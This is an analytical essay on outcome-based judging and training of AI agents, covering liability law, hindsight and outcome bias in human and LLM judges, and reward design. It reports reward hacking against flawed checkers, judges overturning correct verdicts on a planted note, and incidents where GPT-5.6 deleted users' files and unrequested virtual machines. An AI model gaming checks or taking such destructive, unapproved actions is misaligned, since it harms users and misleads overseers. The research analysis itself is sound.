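There is a good case for making an operator pay for bad results, because testing an agent costs money, customers cannot easily see how thoroughly the operator tested it, and the operator decides how many copies to run. But the developer can record what the agent does and reward the agent for taking care, so by Holmstrom's reasoning the developer would not need to rely on results.

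Harris and Raviv (1979) found that there is nothing to gain from monitoring someone who is indifferent to risk, because that person can take on all the gains and losses. An agent that maximises expected reward is indifferent to risk in this sense, but rewarding it only for results may still not be enough. The people in these economic models already know the odds, whereas an agent in training has to learn them from its own results. It may complete many migrations without a backup before it loses a database.

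Liability has limits for companies too. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, notes that a company may be unable to pay for all the harm it does, or may never be sued. A small firm that runs thousands of copies of an agent could easily cause more damage than its assets could cover. Liability beyond that amount gives the firm no extra reason to be careful, so safety rules that apply before anything goes wrong may work better.

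### Compensation without blame

Compensation has to depend on results, because there is nothing to compensate until someone suffers a loss. The argument for it is that people who choose a risky activity and benefit from it should bear the losses it causes others. They can pay without admitting that they decided badly. How much they pay depends on the size of the loss, which may be unrelated to how careful they were.

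The law of war mostly ties compensation to wrongdoing. Reisman's *Compensating Collateral Damage in Elective International Conflict* quotes the two main treaty provisions, from 1907 and 1977. Both make a state liable to pay if it "violates" the rules. If a lawful attack destroys a family's home, the family has no claim under either provision.

In a 2016 article, Crootof argues that states should be strictly liable for serious violations by their autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human direction. Such a weapon could sink a cruise ship by mistake even though nobody had acted intentionally or recklessly, so nobody could be convicted of a war crime. Crootof rejects making negligence a war crime because, she argues, lethal accidents are so common in war that "every commander would be a war criminal". She prefers strict liability partly because it would be nearly impossible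 to prove that any one person had been careless. Citing Shavell, she adds that strict liability would also give states a reason to use such weapons less.

Crootof's later article, also titled *War Torts* (2022), extends the proposal to all acts in armed conflict that harm civilians, including lawful ones. After the strike on the school at Minab, Crootof (2026) argued in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* that compensation would give armed forces a reason to learn from their accidents. Military contractors currently have less reason to do so, because they are protected from product liability while taxpayers, soldiers and foreign civilians bear the consequences of defects.

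In *Frameworks for Accountability*, Abraham objects that Crootof blurs the line between harms that the law of war permits and wrongs that it forbids. He thinks a state should owe reparations only when it has broken that law. This is a fair objection to calling every payment a remedy for a "tort", which means a wrong. The objection has less force against the insurance-like plan that Donilon, Hathaway and Squires propose in *War Hazards Compensation for Civilians* (2026). For eighty years, American law has provided compensation for civilian contractors hurt by the hazards of war. Under the plan, states would offer something similar to any civilian harmed by their military operations.

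Paying for lawful harm could also change how wars are fought. Ronen, in *Avoid or compensate*, expects a rule close to strict liability to disrupt the balance between the warring parties. Shavell's example of pedestrians suggests one way this could happen. If the attacker pays for every civilian death, the defending army has less reason to keep its rockets away from people's homes. Crootof would reduce a state's liability where victims knowingly took an unreasonable risk, but that would not restore the defending army's incentive, because civilians rarely choose where an army stores its rockets.

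States have sometimes paid compensation without accepting blame. In 1988 the American warship Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. Its combat system had labelled the airliner as a fighter jet, and the crew fired despite data suggesting that the plane was no threat. The United States offered the families compensation soon afterwards and in 1996 agreed to pay $61.8 million, but it never admitted fault. Crootof suggests that states may be more willing to pay than to accept moral blame. The payment did not settle whether the crew's decision was reasonable. To judge that, a reviewer would still have needed to ask why they discounted the data.

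If an AI agent skips a backup when the risk of losing the database is 1 in 1,000, and the database is then lost, the operator could pay for the loss and still conclude that the agent was right. But if the operator retrained the agent to avoid every choice that had led to a payment, the agent would start making backups that cost more than they save.

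## Hindsight and outcome bias in human and AI reviewers

Anyone who reviews the Vincennes crew's decision already knows that the plane was an airliner. This knowledge can distort the review through hindsight bias or outcome bias. Hindsight bias makes a result look more foreseeable than it was, and outcome bias makes a decision look worse because of its result, even when the result provides no new information about the quality of the decision.

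Suppose an engineer skips a backup before a migration that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying the database, and the database is destroyed. A reviewer with hindsight bias might decide that the risk must have looked more like 1 in 100. A reviewer with outcome bias accepts the figure of 1 in 1,000 but still marks the engineer down because the database was lost. In the earlier example, skipping the backup was the better choice at any risk below 1 in 510, so hindsight bias would reverse the verdict even if it only doubled the reviewer's estimate of the risk.

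A written record of the odds can correct hindsight bias, but it does little about outcome bias, because a reviewer with outcome bias already accepts the odds. To find out which bias a reviewer has, someone has to ask them to estimate the risk as well as rate the decision.

### Experiments with people

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published the classic experiment on hindsight bias in 1975. He gave 100 students a short account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and asked how likely each of four results had been. One group did not learn how the war ended, and the other four groups each read that a different result had occurred. Students who did not know the result gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57%. For a Gurkha victory, the figures were 21% and 38%.

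Some of this increase may have been reasonable, because a short account leaves a lot out and the result is a clue to what is missing. But in another experiment Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the result, and they still gave it too high a probability.

Chen and colleagues repeated that second experiment in 2021 with 890 people and found an average effect of about d = 0.6, where d is the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread of answers within a group. A 2004 meta-analysis by Guilbault and colleagues of 252 effects from 95 studies found an average of 0.39. With an effect of that size, if one person who knows the result and one who doesn't are picked at random, the one who knows it gives it the higher probability about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no bias. The bias is modest but very well established. *Complexity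 in simulation-based education* cites a review that found more than 800 published articles on it.

Baron and Hershey tested outcome bias in five studies with undergraduates. In one case, a surgeon operated on a man with a heart condition, knowing that 8% of such patients die from the operation. The students understood that they had all the relevant information the surgeon had, but they rated the decision as better when the patient survived than when he died. In studies of gambles, they also rated a choice more highly if the option the gambler had turned down would have ended badly. Those who were asked said that outcomes should not count in such ratings. In 2023, Aiyer and colleagues replicated the first study with 692 people online, and even those who said that outcomes should not count showed the bias.

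Outcome bias also affects professionals judging their own field. For a 1991 study, Caplan, Posner and Cheney asked 112 anaesthetists to review 21 cases in which a patient had been harmed. Each case had two versions that described identical care, one ending in temporary injury and the other in permanent injury. The severity of the injury significantly affected the ratings of care in 15 of the 21 cases. When the researchers changed a temporary injury to a permanent one, the share of reviewers who called the care appropriate fell by 31 percentage points. Some reviewers may have taken a permanent injury as a sign of mistakes that the case description left out. Baron and Hershey had tried to prevent this inference in their study by giving students all the facts.

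In a 1995 study of legal judgments, Kamin and Rachlinski asked some participants whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding. Others read much the same evidence, but were told that a flood had happened and asked whether the city had been negligent not to take the precaution. Only 24% of the first group thought the city should take it, but 57% of the second group found the city negligent. If real cases went the same way, a city could skip a precaution that most people had advised against and still be found negligent after a flood.

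### Reactions to a machine's mistakes

People sometimes judge machines more harshly than humans for the same result. In several experiments on driverless cars, participants blamed the machine more than a human driver for identical harm. For their 2021 book *How Humans Judge Machines*, Hidalgo and colleagues compared Americans' reactions to human and machine actions across dozens of scenarios and concluded that people tend to judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes. If that is right, people will judge an AI agent more harshly than an engineer when a good decision turns out badly through bad luck.

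But Awad and colleagues reported in 2020 that when a person and a machine shared control of a car and both made a mistake, participants blamed the machine less than the person.

Mistakes also affect trust. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey showed in 2015 that people who had watched a statistical model make forecasts became less willing to rely on it, even if they had seen it outperform a human forecaster. They lost confidence in the model faster than in a person who made similar mistakes. This can be rational, because many copies of an AI agent may share the same flaw, whereas one engineer's lapse is weak evidence about other engineers. The possibility of a shared flaw is a reason to check the other copies, but it isn't a reason to think worse of a decision that was sound given the odds.

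### Tests of language models

Developers often use a large language model (LLM) to grade the work of other AI systems, a practice called LLM-as-a-judge. The closest direct test suggests that LLMs are no less prone to hindsight and outcome bias than people, though the models in it are now very old. Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*, repeated an experiment by Kneer and Skoczeń in which the same act ends either harmlessly or badly. Each model estimated the risk, was told how the story ended, and then answered six questions about probability, recklessness, negligence, blame and punishment.

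The ending changed the answers of GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 to all six questions, with effects between d = 1.43 and d = 5.97. The largest effect among people was d = 0.83. The ending changed the answers of Google's Gemini Pro to only two questions, but that model gave just 28 usable responses out of 100.

Part of the difference between people and models comes from how d is calculated. The models' answers varied only about half as much as people's, so the same gap in ratings produces a d nearly twice as large. Adjusting for this would raise the human d from 0.83 to about 1.5, similar to the smallest effect among the three models but far below the largest.

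*Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) examines what current models learn from bad luck. Nakayashiki wrote 256 scenarios in which an agent could use either of two tools, one with a clearly better record. A model read about a previous run and wrote a lesson from it. A new session of the same model then received the lesson and the full record of both tools, and chose a tool for the next run.

When given a lesson from a chance failure of the better tool, the 11 models that Nakayashiki tested chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time, compared with 0.4% when given an irrelevant note instead. Not all of those choices were clear mistakes. In half the scenarios, the record stated that failures were independent, and the lesson raised the rate of choosing the worse tool by only about 4 percentage points. In the other half, it raised the rate by 18 points, but a model could reasonably suspect that the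 cause of the failure was still present.

The models also differed widely. Qwen 3.8 Max chose the worse tool 39.1% of the time after an unlucky failure, while Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never did. Lucky successes of the worse tool had almost no effect on the panel as a whole. This result does not support Otto's warning about dumb luck, perhaps because the record clearly showed which tool was better.

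Nakayashiki measured the models' next choice, not their rating of the previous one. The same paper cites 2026 work by Matsuura and colleagues in which models' clinical judgments shifted when they saw the complete timeline of a case. But there seems to be no published test in which current models rate the same decision by an AI agent after a good result and after a bad one.

Such a test would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could take 200 decisions from agents' logs, half good and half bad by the odds stated in the log, and cut each log off just before the result. They would then make three versions of each, with a good result, a bad result or none, and show the judge each version in a fresh session. The judge would estimate the risk as it appeared at the time and rate the decision from 0 to 100. Hindsight bias would appear as a higher risk estimate after a bad result, and outcome bias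 as a lower rating with the risk estimate unchanged.

If the gap between the two ratings of a decision had a standard deviation of 20 points across cases, 200 decisions would be enough to measure the average gap to within about 3 points. The researchers should also compare this average with the gap between the ratings of good and bad decisions. A judge is still useful if it takes off 5 points for bad luck and 40 for bad judgment, but not if those numbers are swapped.

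### Broken reasoning behind a right answer

A judge can also give too much weight to a correct final answer by ignoring errors in the reasoning behind it. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) call this "fallacy oversight" in *Justice or Prejudice?*. One of their examples is the argument that 3.8 is larger than 3.11 because it has fewer digits. The conclusion is true, but the same argument would also imply that 3.1 is larger than 3.88.

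Some newer judges do notice such errors. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) ran the test on eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each possible verdict instead of writing text. When the researchers gave the better of two answers broken reasoning, the typical model's probability for that answer fell by 0.83. But these judges could compare the flawed argument with a sound one for the same question, while someone reviewing an agent's work often has only one run to look at.

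For agents, the problem may be that the judge never sees the reasoning. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, planted faults in correct runs, including four kinds that left the agent's final reply unchanged. A judge that saw only the user's request and the final reply flagged between 34% and 76% of the runs with these faults. It could not have detected the faults, because it saw exactly the same text for the correct runs, and it flagged many of those too. When Mohammadi told the same model to check each step, it flagged every one of these faults and none of 100 correct runs.

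### Deferring to a suggested verdict

More evidence does not help if the judge defers to somebody else's opinion. In *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), Brown, Pahwa and colleagues gave judges the full record of an agent's work and tools to inspect the files or databases it had changed. They then added a note saying that an expert had reviewed the run and reached the opposite verdict to the one the judge gave without the note. The note led judges to reverse up to 40% of their correct verdicts, depending on the model and the task.

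In one case, a judge scored an agent's database migration with and without a note saying that the agent had failed. Both times, the judge confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived. It gave the run a score of 0.99 without the note, but with the note it gave 0.70 and failed the run.

Two of the four judges were Claude models. In 67% to 75% of their harmful reversals, these two had investigated properly and reached the right conclusion before deferring to the note. Even a casual remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the run reversed about one in ten correct verdicts. On four of the five sets of tasks, the judges were easier to persuade to fail good work than to pass bad work.

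This does not prove that the judges have outcome bias, because a suggested verdict is different from a bad result. But incident reports often contain both. A reviewer who reads "the agent wrongly deleted the database" learns both what happened and what somebody thinks of it.

### What reduces the bias

The most reliable remedy is to hide the result, because reviewers cannot be influenced by what they do not know. This fails if they can guess the result, as they can when only failures come up for review. A language model may also remember real events from its training. *HindsightBench* (2026), an audit of 15 models, cites evidence that models asked about a past decision can draw on knowledge of what happened next, even after researchers have removed the names.

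Telling reviewers to ignore the result does not reliably remove hindsight bias. It did not do so in Fischhoff's experiment, and Kamin and Rachlinski found no significant benefit from a procedure meant to counteract the bias. Instructions can still help somewhat. *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias* (Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler, 2022) reports an experiment in which people who already knew the result lowered their estimates when asked to judge as if they didn't know it.

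Models have similar trouble ignoring information they have been given. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation* (2026) reports that telling a model to disregard information works less well than withholding it, although the tests concerned demographic bias and flattery, not outcomes. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), including an earlier score in the prompt shifted the ratings of seven of the eight models. In tests on one model and one task, neither step-by-step reasoning nor an explicit warning reduced the shift.

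Asking reviewers to estimate the risk before they learn the outcome also helps less than it might seem. Kneer and Skoczeń's participants gave similar estimates before they learned the ending, but afterwards those who read the bad ending gave higher probabilities and assigned more blame, with effects above d = 0.46. An early judgment is useful mainly if the reviewer can't revise it, for example if they record a rating of the decision that nobody can change later.

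Showing people both endings worked better. In another of Kneer and Skoczeń's experiments, doing so left only small effects on probability, recklessness and negligence (at most 0.26), though larger effects remained for blame and punishment. Almeida and colleagues report that seeing both endings removed the significant differences in GPT-4's answers about probability, recklessness and negligence. Claude 2.1 still showed large effects on most questions, and most of Llama 2's effects grew.

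Reviewers can also try to reduce hindsight bias by listing reasons why things might have turned out differently. In a 1988 study, Arkes and colleagues asked neuropsychologists to give a reason for each possible diagnosis, and fewer of them then showed the bias. But trying to make a long list can increase it. Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker found in 2002 that people who had to think of ten alternatives saw the actual result as more inevitable, apparently because they found the task so hard.

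Nakayashiki added three sentences to the instructions for models that write lessons from their own runs, asking them to judge whether the decision was sound given what was known beforehand. This cut the rate of switching to the worse tool from 11.6% to 7.5%. Using the same instructions after successes and failures, and allowing the model to say that nothing needed to change, cut it to 3.1%. Neither change did much for Mistral Large 4, whose rate stayed between 15% and 19%.

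Brown and colleagues tested four ways to stop a judge from deferring to the expert's note. They also counted how often the note corrected a wrong verdict.

| Remedy | Correct verdicts overturned | Wrong verdicts corrected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% |
| Tell the judge not to trust earlier reviews | 5% | 12% |
| Add guidance drawn from the judge's past runs | 8% | 13% |
| Require evidence for each criterion | 16% | 19% |
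| Have a second pass check any failing verdict | 16% | 29% |

The one-line warning prevented the most harm, but it also made the judge ignore good advice. If the note always contradicts the judge, as it did in this experiment, the warning saves 13 of every 100 correct verdicts but prevents 18 of every 100 wrong ones from being corrected. It therefore improves accuracy only if the judge, on its own, would be right more than about 58% of the time. The researchers wrote the warning knowing what kind of note the judge would see, so it would probably work less well against a suggestion they had not expected.

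## Training AI agents on outcomes

An outcome reward depends only on the result, whereas even reviewers with outcome bias look at the decision itself. Over enough runs, an outcome reward can still teach an agent to make decisions that are good given the information available at the time. This works only if the training runs contain the real risks in the right proportions and the grader detects the harm.

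### From a reward to a change in the policy

An agent's policy depends on a large set of adjustable numbers. A basic way to train it, called the policy gradient, repeats four steps:

1. The agent attempts the task, choosing each action at random with the probabilities its policy gives.
2. A grader examines the result and assigns a reward, R.
3. For each action the agent took, the training program works out which small change to the numbers would make that action more likely.
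4. The program changes the numbers in that direction by an amount proportional to R, or in the opposite direction if R is negative.

Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, gives the formula for runs that either succeed or fail. It also holds for rewards in units:

∇V = E[R × Σ ∇ log π(a given h)]

Here V is the average reward, and π(a given h) is the probability that the agent takes action a after history h, which is everything it has observed so far. The symbol ∇ marks the direction of change, Σ sums over the actions in a run, and E is the average over all possible runs.

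Suppose the database agent has one adjustable number, and raising it makes skipping the backup more likely. While the agent skips half the time, the log term is +0.5 for skipping and −0.5 for backing up (with the usual logistic formula for the probability). Multiplying by the reward gives the push towards skipping:

| Run | Probability | Reward | Push towards skipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skips, database survives | 49.5% | 100 | +50 |
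| Skips, database destroyed | 0.5% | −5,000 | −2,500 |
| Backs up | 50% | 90 | −45 |

The average push is 0.495 × 50 − 0.005 × 2,500 − 0.5 × 45 = −10.25, so training makes the agent skip less often. Almost half the runs push it the wrong way, toward skipping more often, but the rare disaster is bad enough to make the average negative.

### Why luck averages out

The same result follows from the formula. Take all the runs in which the agent has seen the same history h and chosen the same action a. The log term is identical in all of them, and only R varies. Averaging over everything that could happen next replaces R with Q(h, a), the expected reward given what the agent had observed and what it did:

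∇V = E[Σ Q(h, a) × ∇ log π(a given h)]

For the database agent, Q, the expected value of an action, is 49 for skipping the backup and 90 for backing up. A judge applying the ex ante standard would use the same values. Training still scores each run by its result, so luck affects individual scores and averages out only over many runs.

A danger the agent could not have foreseen also lowers its reward, but on average this doesn't teach it to prefer either option if the danger is equally likely with both. Suppose a power cut hits one run in 100, whatever the agent does, and lowers the reward by 200 units. Both expected values fall by 2, to 47 and 88, so the gap between them remains 41.

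If the agent can see a clue, the histories and the values of Q both differ. With enough runs, the agent can learn to skip the backup if it reads a log file that shows a risk of 1 in 1,000, and to make one if the file shows 1 in 100.

Reading the file is an action, so outcome training can in principle also teach an agent to look for information. In the earlier example, where there was a 5% chance that the true risk was 1 in 100, reading the file gained 1.54 units on average after subtracting the units lost to the delay. But the occasional loss of 5,000 makes the rewards very noisy. For a gain that small to be two standard errors above zero, it would take roughly 110,000 runs with the file and as many without it. The difference between skipping the backup and making it is larger, so about 600 runs without a backup would be enough to meet the same threshold.

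### How developers reward agents

Software suits this kind of training because a program can check the result. OpenAI's *Addendum to o3 and o4-mini system card* (2025) describes codex-1, a coding agent trained by reinforcement learning on real coding tasks, partly so that it would keep running tests until they passed. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* (2025), GPT-5-Codex had the same kind of training.

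The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a minimal outcome-based reward. A short program runs the tests on the agent's code and returns 1 if they pass, or 0 if they fail or take more than three seconds.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of such automatically checked rewards. A popular method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has a model attempt the same task several times. Each attempt's score is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Subtracting the average estimates the advantage, which is how much better an action is than the agent's usual behaviour in the same situation.

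*CodeMidas* (2026) describes coding agents that learn through GRPO from automatically written tests. *ExecCritic* (2026) describes training a model to write software tests, using eight attempts at each of 16 problems per batch.

A reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure reflects the odds of success but not the stakes, because destroying a database and misspelling a file name both score 0. Suppose a database migration succeeds 99% of the time without a backup, for an average reward of 0.99. Making a backup prevents every loss but causes 2% of runs to exceed a time limit and score 0. An agent that makes backups then averages 0.98, so training favours one that skips them. Limits of this kind are common. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) describes training in which a run that uses up its allowance of text gets a reward of 0.

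### Disasters too rare to appear

Even a reward that counts the full 5,000 units can mislead an agent that practises on too few runs. The table shows how often a set of runs without backups contains no loss.

| Runs without a backup | Chance that none loses a database |
|---|---|
| 8 | 92% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 299 | 5% |

In a set of fewer than 510 runs, skipping does better overall only when there are no losses, but small sets usually have none.

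Adding more groups normally corrects this, because the occasional loss is large enough to outweigh many small gains. GRPO's division by the standard deviation can prevent that correction. Suppose four of the eight attempts skip the backup and four make one:

| Databases lost | Chance | Score of a safe skip | Score of a failed skip | Score of a backup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | +1 | – | −1 |
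| One | 4% | +0.38 | −2.65 | +0.38 |

The division shrinks a loss of 5,000 units to a score of −2.65, while a gain of 10 units still produces a gap of 2 between the scores of attempts in the other groups. Averaged over all possible groups, a skipped backup scores about +0.95, so an agent that starts from this mix will learn to skip more often, and more data will not change that. Without the division, a skipped backup scores −20.5 on average, which pushes the agent to skip less often. Gupta and Joshi mention a variant, Dr. GRPO, that leaves the division out, and the settings in *ExecCritic* also disable it.

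Filtering training tasks can make rare disasters even rarer in the training data. An agent learns nothing from a group of attempts that all get the same reward, so some developers discard such groups. *CodeMidas* describes a filter that keeps only tasks with both successful and failed attempts. This saves computing time, but if eight agents attempt a risky migration without a backup, and each has a 1% chance of failing, there is a 92% chance that they all succeed and a filter like this one removes the task.

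*F-GRPO* (Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2026) studies a related problem, in which small groups of sampled answers miss rare correct ones and training concentrates on the common ones. Its method improved results in mathematics while keeping the group size at eight. The experiments did not involve rare disasters, which are harder to deal with because the agent may appear to have nothing left to learn.

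Agents can run far more times after release than before it. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that events nobody saw during development are likely to become prominent in use. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) gives the deletion of a live database as an example and notes that a one-in-a-billion failure could happen many times if a billion people run agents continuously.

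The method in that paper uses importance sampling, which makes rare events common in the test and then gives them less weight. A developer could apply this to a simulated migration by raising the chance of a loss from 1% to 50%. Each loss would then get a weight of 0.01 ÷ 0.5 = 0.02, and each success a weight of 0.99 ÷ 0.5 = 1.98. The average would still be correct, at 0.5 × 0.02 × (−5,000) + 0.5 × 1.98 × 100 = 49, and only one in 256 groups of eight would contain no loss. The developer has to have thought of the danger already, and has to know its true probability to set the weights.

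Bad luck can also make an agent too careful. Even if the true risk is only 1 in 1,000, one early loss could push the agent towards always making a backup. It would then rarely skip the backup, so it would gather little evidence that the risk is low.

### Dangers missing from the training environment

More practice doesn't help if the danger is absent from training. Developers usually train agents on copies of software that they can reset after each run. If the migration tool in such a copy never fails, the agent always gets a higher reward for skipping the backup. The average rewards are then accurate for the training environment but not for real use, where the tool can fail, and more runs will only make the agent skip the backup more consistently.

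OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that earlier Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across changes the user had made during the task. OpenAI therefore trained GPT-5.3-Codex with a simulated user who made conflicting edits while the model worked, and rewarded the model if it did not undo them.

OpenAI had deployed some earlier models with extra instructions to be cautious. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says the company trained GPT-5.6 to avoid overwriting data even without such instructions. In a test with user changes planted in the working files, the largest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 0.83 for leaving those changes alone, slightly below GPT-5.5's 0.88. Both models scored 0.44 for completing the task correctly while leaving the data intact.

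Within days of the system card's publication in July 2026, developers reported that GPT-5.6 had deleted their files and databases (OECD, *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss*, 2026). Willison (2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's Codex team, as explaining that this happened most often when the user had given the model full access without a sandbox, a barrier that confines an agent to certain files. The model tried to change the variable that holds the home folder's location so that it pointed to a temporary folder, then deleted the home folder by mistake. Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files* reports that Sottiaux also suggested a way to reduce the risk.

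The published evidence that outcome rewards lead agents to take actions users would object to is indirect. In simulations of its own staff's coding work, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol took actions a user would strongly object to more often than GPT-5.5 did, though the absolute rate was low. In one real case, a user allowed GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three virtual machines. It could not find them, so it deleted three others without asking, and work may have been lost.

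OpenAI suspects that part of the increase came from the model's greater persistence. Rewarding an agent only for finishing gives it a reason to persist, so outcome training could have contributed. Testing this would require training two models that differ only in whether the reward accounts for damage, and OpenAI has published no such comparison. The tendency isn't inevitable. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take potentially destructive actions.

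### Graders that see only the end state

A danger can be present in training but not affect the reward if the grader doesn't detect the damage. In *Terminal-Universe* (2026), tests for most tasks check the state of the agent's working files after it finishes. Such a test can confirm that a new database works, but it won't show that the agent ignored a warning or damaged another database unless the test's author included a check for that.

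Suppose the grader notices only one lost database in ten and records the other nine as successes. Skipping the backup then appears to be worth 0.999 × 100 − 0.001 × 5,000 = 94.9 units, compared with 90 for making it. Making the backup scores higher only if the grader notices at least about one loss in five.

Noisy rewards don't always do this much harm. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the kind of error a checker makes matters more than how often it makes one. If a checker randomly accepts a share x of bad answers and rejects a share y of good ones, the difference in average reward between good and bad answers is multiplied by 1 − x − y. With x = 0.1 and y = 0.2, the difference falls to 70% of its true size, and the model usually just learns more slowly.

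Models can often tolerate a lot of this noise, but the amount varies by model. In one study in the review, a small Qwen model's score on a mathematics test rose from 4.82% to 72.02% even though researchers had reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions. With correct rewards, it reached 75.85%. Another model, Llama-3.1-8B, collapsed when 30% of rewards were wrong.

Errors that a model can learn to trigger are far more damaging than random ones. In another experiment, the checker also accepted wrong answers that contained the word "python". The model's success rate ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for training without the flaw. Luck in a migration is more like random error, because the agent cannot choose to be lucky. But the agent can exploit a grader that never detects the damage, since it can earn the 10 units every time by skipping the backup.

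Real tests sometimes pass incorrect code. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of software problems, in which an automated attacker found a patch that was known to be wrong but passed the tests on 28.5% of the sampled problems. *Beyond the Verdict* reports a different shortcut in a model learning to judge whether code was correct. About 85% of the training examples were incorrect, so the model could earn rewards by rejecting nearly everything. Its training reward rose while its accuracy on new examples stayed between 56% and 58%. The researchers then gave little reward for a correct rejection unless the model also produced a working counterexample.

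Some developers now examine whole runs to improve their tests. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes training in which a coding agent attempts each task four times and an auditing agent receives the four patches, the test results and the full logs. The auditing agent could notice that an attempt passed by luck or by cheating, which it could not do from the final files alone.

A reward that arrives only at the end also fails to separate good steps from bad ones. *Semantic Consistency Policy Optimization for Reinforcement Learning of LLM Agents* (2026) observes that such rewards give every step of a failed run the same negative signal, even the correct ones. This error should average out over many runs, because a good step will appear in more successes than failures, but long tasks may need a very large number of runs. Some developers use process rewards, which score individual steps, to reduce the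 number of runs needed.

### Copying the lucky

A simpler way to use outcomes is to collect many runs, keep the ones that ended well and train the agent to copy them. This avoids much of the complexity of reinforcement learning, and language model developers often do it. *Terminal-Universe* describes applying such a filter to most of its runs, keeping only those that pass every test.

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) showed in *You Can't Count on Luck* how training agents on outcomes can go wrong. They studied systems such as the Decision Transformer, which learns from past runs to predict what action usually comes before a given score. The user asks for a high score to get good behaviour.

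Their simplest example has three actions. One is safe and always earns 1, and the other two are gambles that lose money on average. One of the gambles earns 1 half the time but averages −2.5. If the past runs tried each action equally often, two thirds of the runs that earned exactly 1 used the safe action and one third used this gamble. A system that copies those runs will therefore gamble a third of the time and average (2/3) × 1 + (1/3) × (−2.5) ≈ −0.17, when it could have earned 1 every time by choosing the safe action.

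More data does not help, because the selection has removed the gambles that lost, so every gamble in the remaining runs succeeded. Paster and colleagues proved that, even with unlimited data, this kind of system can reliably reach a goal only if whether a run reaches it is independent of how chance events in that run turn out. A final score usually fails this condition because it depends partly on chance.

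ESPER corrects for luck by sorting runs into groups that don't depend on it and labeling each run with its group's average score. In the database example, a successful run without a backup would get the label 49 instead of 100, so an agent asked for a high score would make the backup. On a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, ESPER won about 81% of games, while an older system that imitated runs based on their final scores won 57%. The older system did no better with 5 million steps of data than with 250,000.

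According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), a 2022 proof showed that copying by score finds the best policy only under strict conditions, one of which is that chance plays almost no part. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes a later system that replaces a run's actual score with a learned estimate of its expected value.

Russo defends a narrower version of the method. He proves that copying successful runs exactly can never lower the success rate, as long as "success" matches what the developer wants. But the improvement may be very small. If the database agent skips half its backups and copies every run in which the database survived, it will skip 49.5 ÷ 99.5 = 49.7% of them in the next round. Reaching 10% would take about 219 rounds.

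A developer might train the agent on only the best runs, say those that earned at least 95 units. Every run with a backup earned 90, so the agent would train only on runs that skipped the backup and got lucky, and after one round it would never make a backup.

Russo illustrates the same danger with 100 options. Ninety-nine are volatile and average 0.5, while one reliably gives about 0.9. Raising the cut-off for success helps at first, because the reliable option passes it more often than the others. If the cut-off is too high, only lucky draws from the volatile options pass, and performance falls.

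He also shows that throwing away failures is less of a problem than it looks. When the reward is 1 or 0, failed runs contribute nothing to the policy gradient either. If the agent is trained to copy successes from fresh runs and updated once before collecting more, the policy moves in the same direction as it would under the policy gradient. The problem in the database example is that the definition of success ignores the size of the losses.

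Chance affects outcomes less when an agent only writes text, because each word it chooses is simply added to the page. When an agent uses tools, servers can crash and other people can change the data, so training it to copy its successes is more likely to reinforce decisions that worked by luck.

### Giving more weight to the worst cases

Some researchers account for rare disasters by training agents to maximise a risk-sensitive objective instead of the average reward. Such an objective gives extra weight to bad results. A common choice is conditional value at risk (CVaR), which *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) describes as the average of the worst cases. *RiskPO* (2025) applies a risk-based objective to training with automatically checked rewards.

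The table applies CVaR to the worst 5% of runs without a backup. A backup always earns 90.

| Risk of losing the database | Expected value of skipping | Average of the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 49 | −920 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 94.9 | −2 |
| 1 in 20,000 | 99.7 | 94.9 |

At a risk of 1 in 100, the backup is worthwhile by expected value and even more so by CVaR. At 1 in 1,000, it is still worthwhile by CVaR but no longer by expected value. With 5% CVaR, skipping the backup is worthwhile only if the risk is below 1 in 10,200, compared with 1 in 510 using expected value.

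If the 5,000 units already include all the harm to the owner, that extra caution will lead an agent trained on CVaR to waste money on backups. If the developer has probably underestimated the harm, some extra caution is a reasonable correction, though raising the number would be more accurate.

A model's own randomness is different from chance in the world. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) sets out an objective in which the bad cases are the worst responses a model might give to the same prompt. A developer who wanted to protect databases would also have to include failures of the migration tool.

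CVaR also cannot make up for missing data. If 100 runs without a backup contain no loss, even the worst five earned 100 units each, and skipping the backup still appears better. The developer therefore has to include the danger in training, as OpenAI did with its simulated user. An estimate based on the worst 5% also generally needs more practice runs than an ordinary average, because it uses only five runs in every 100.

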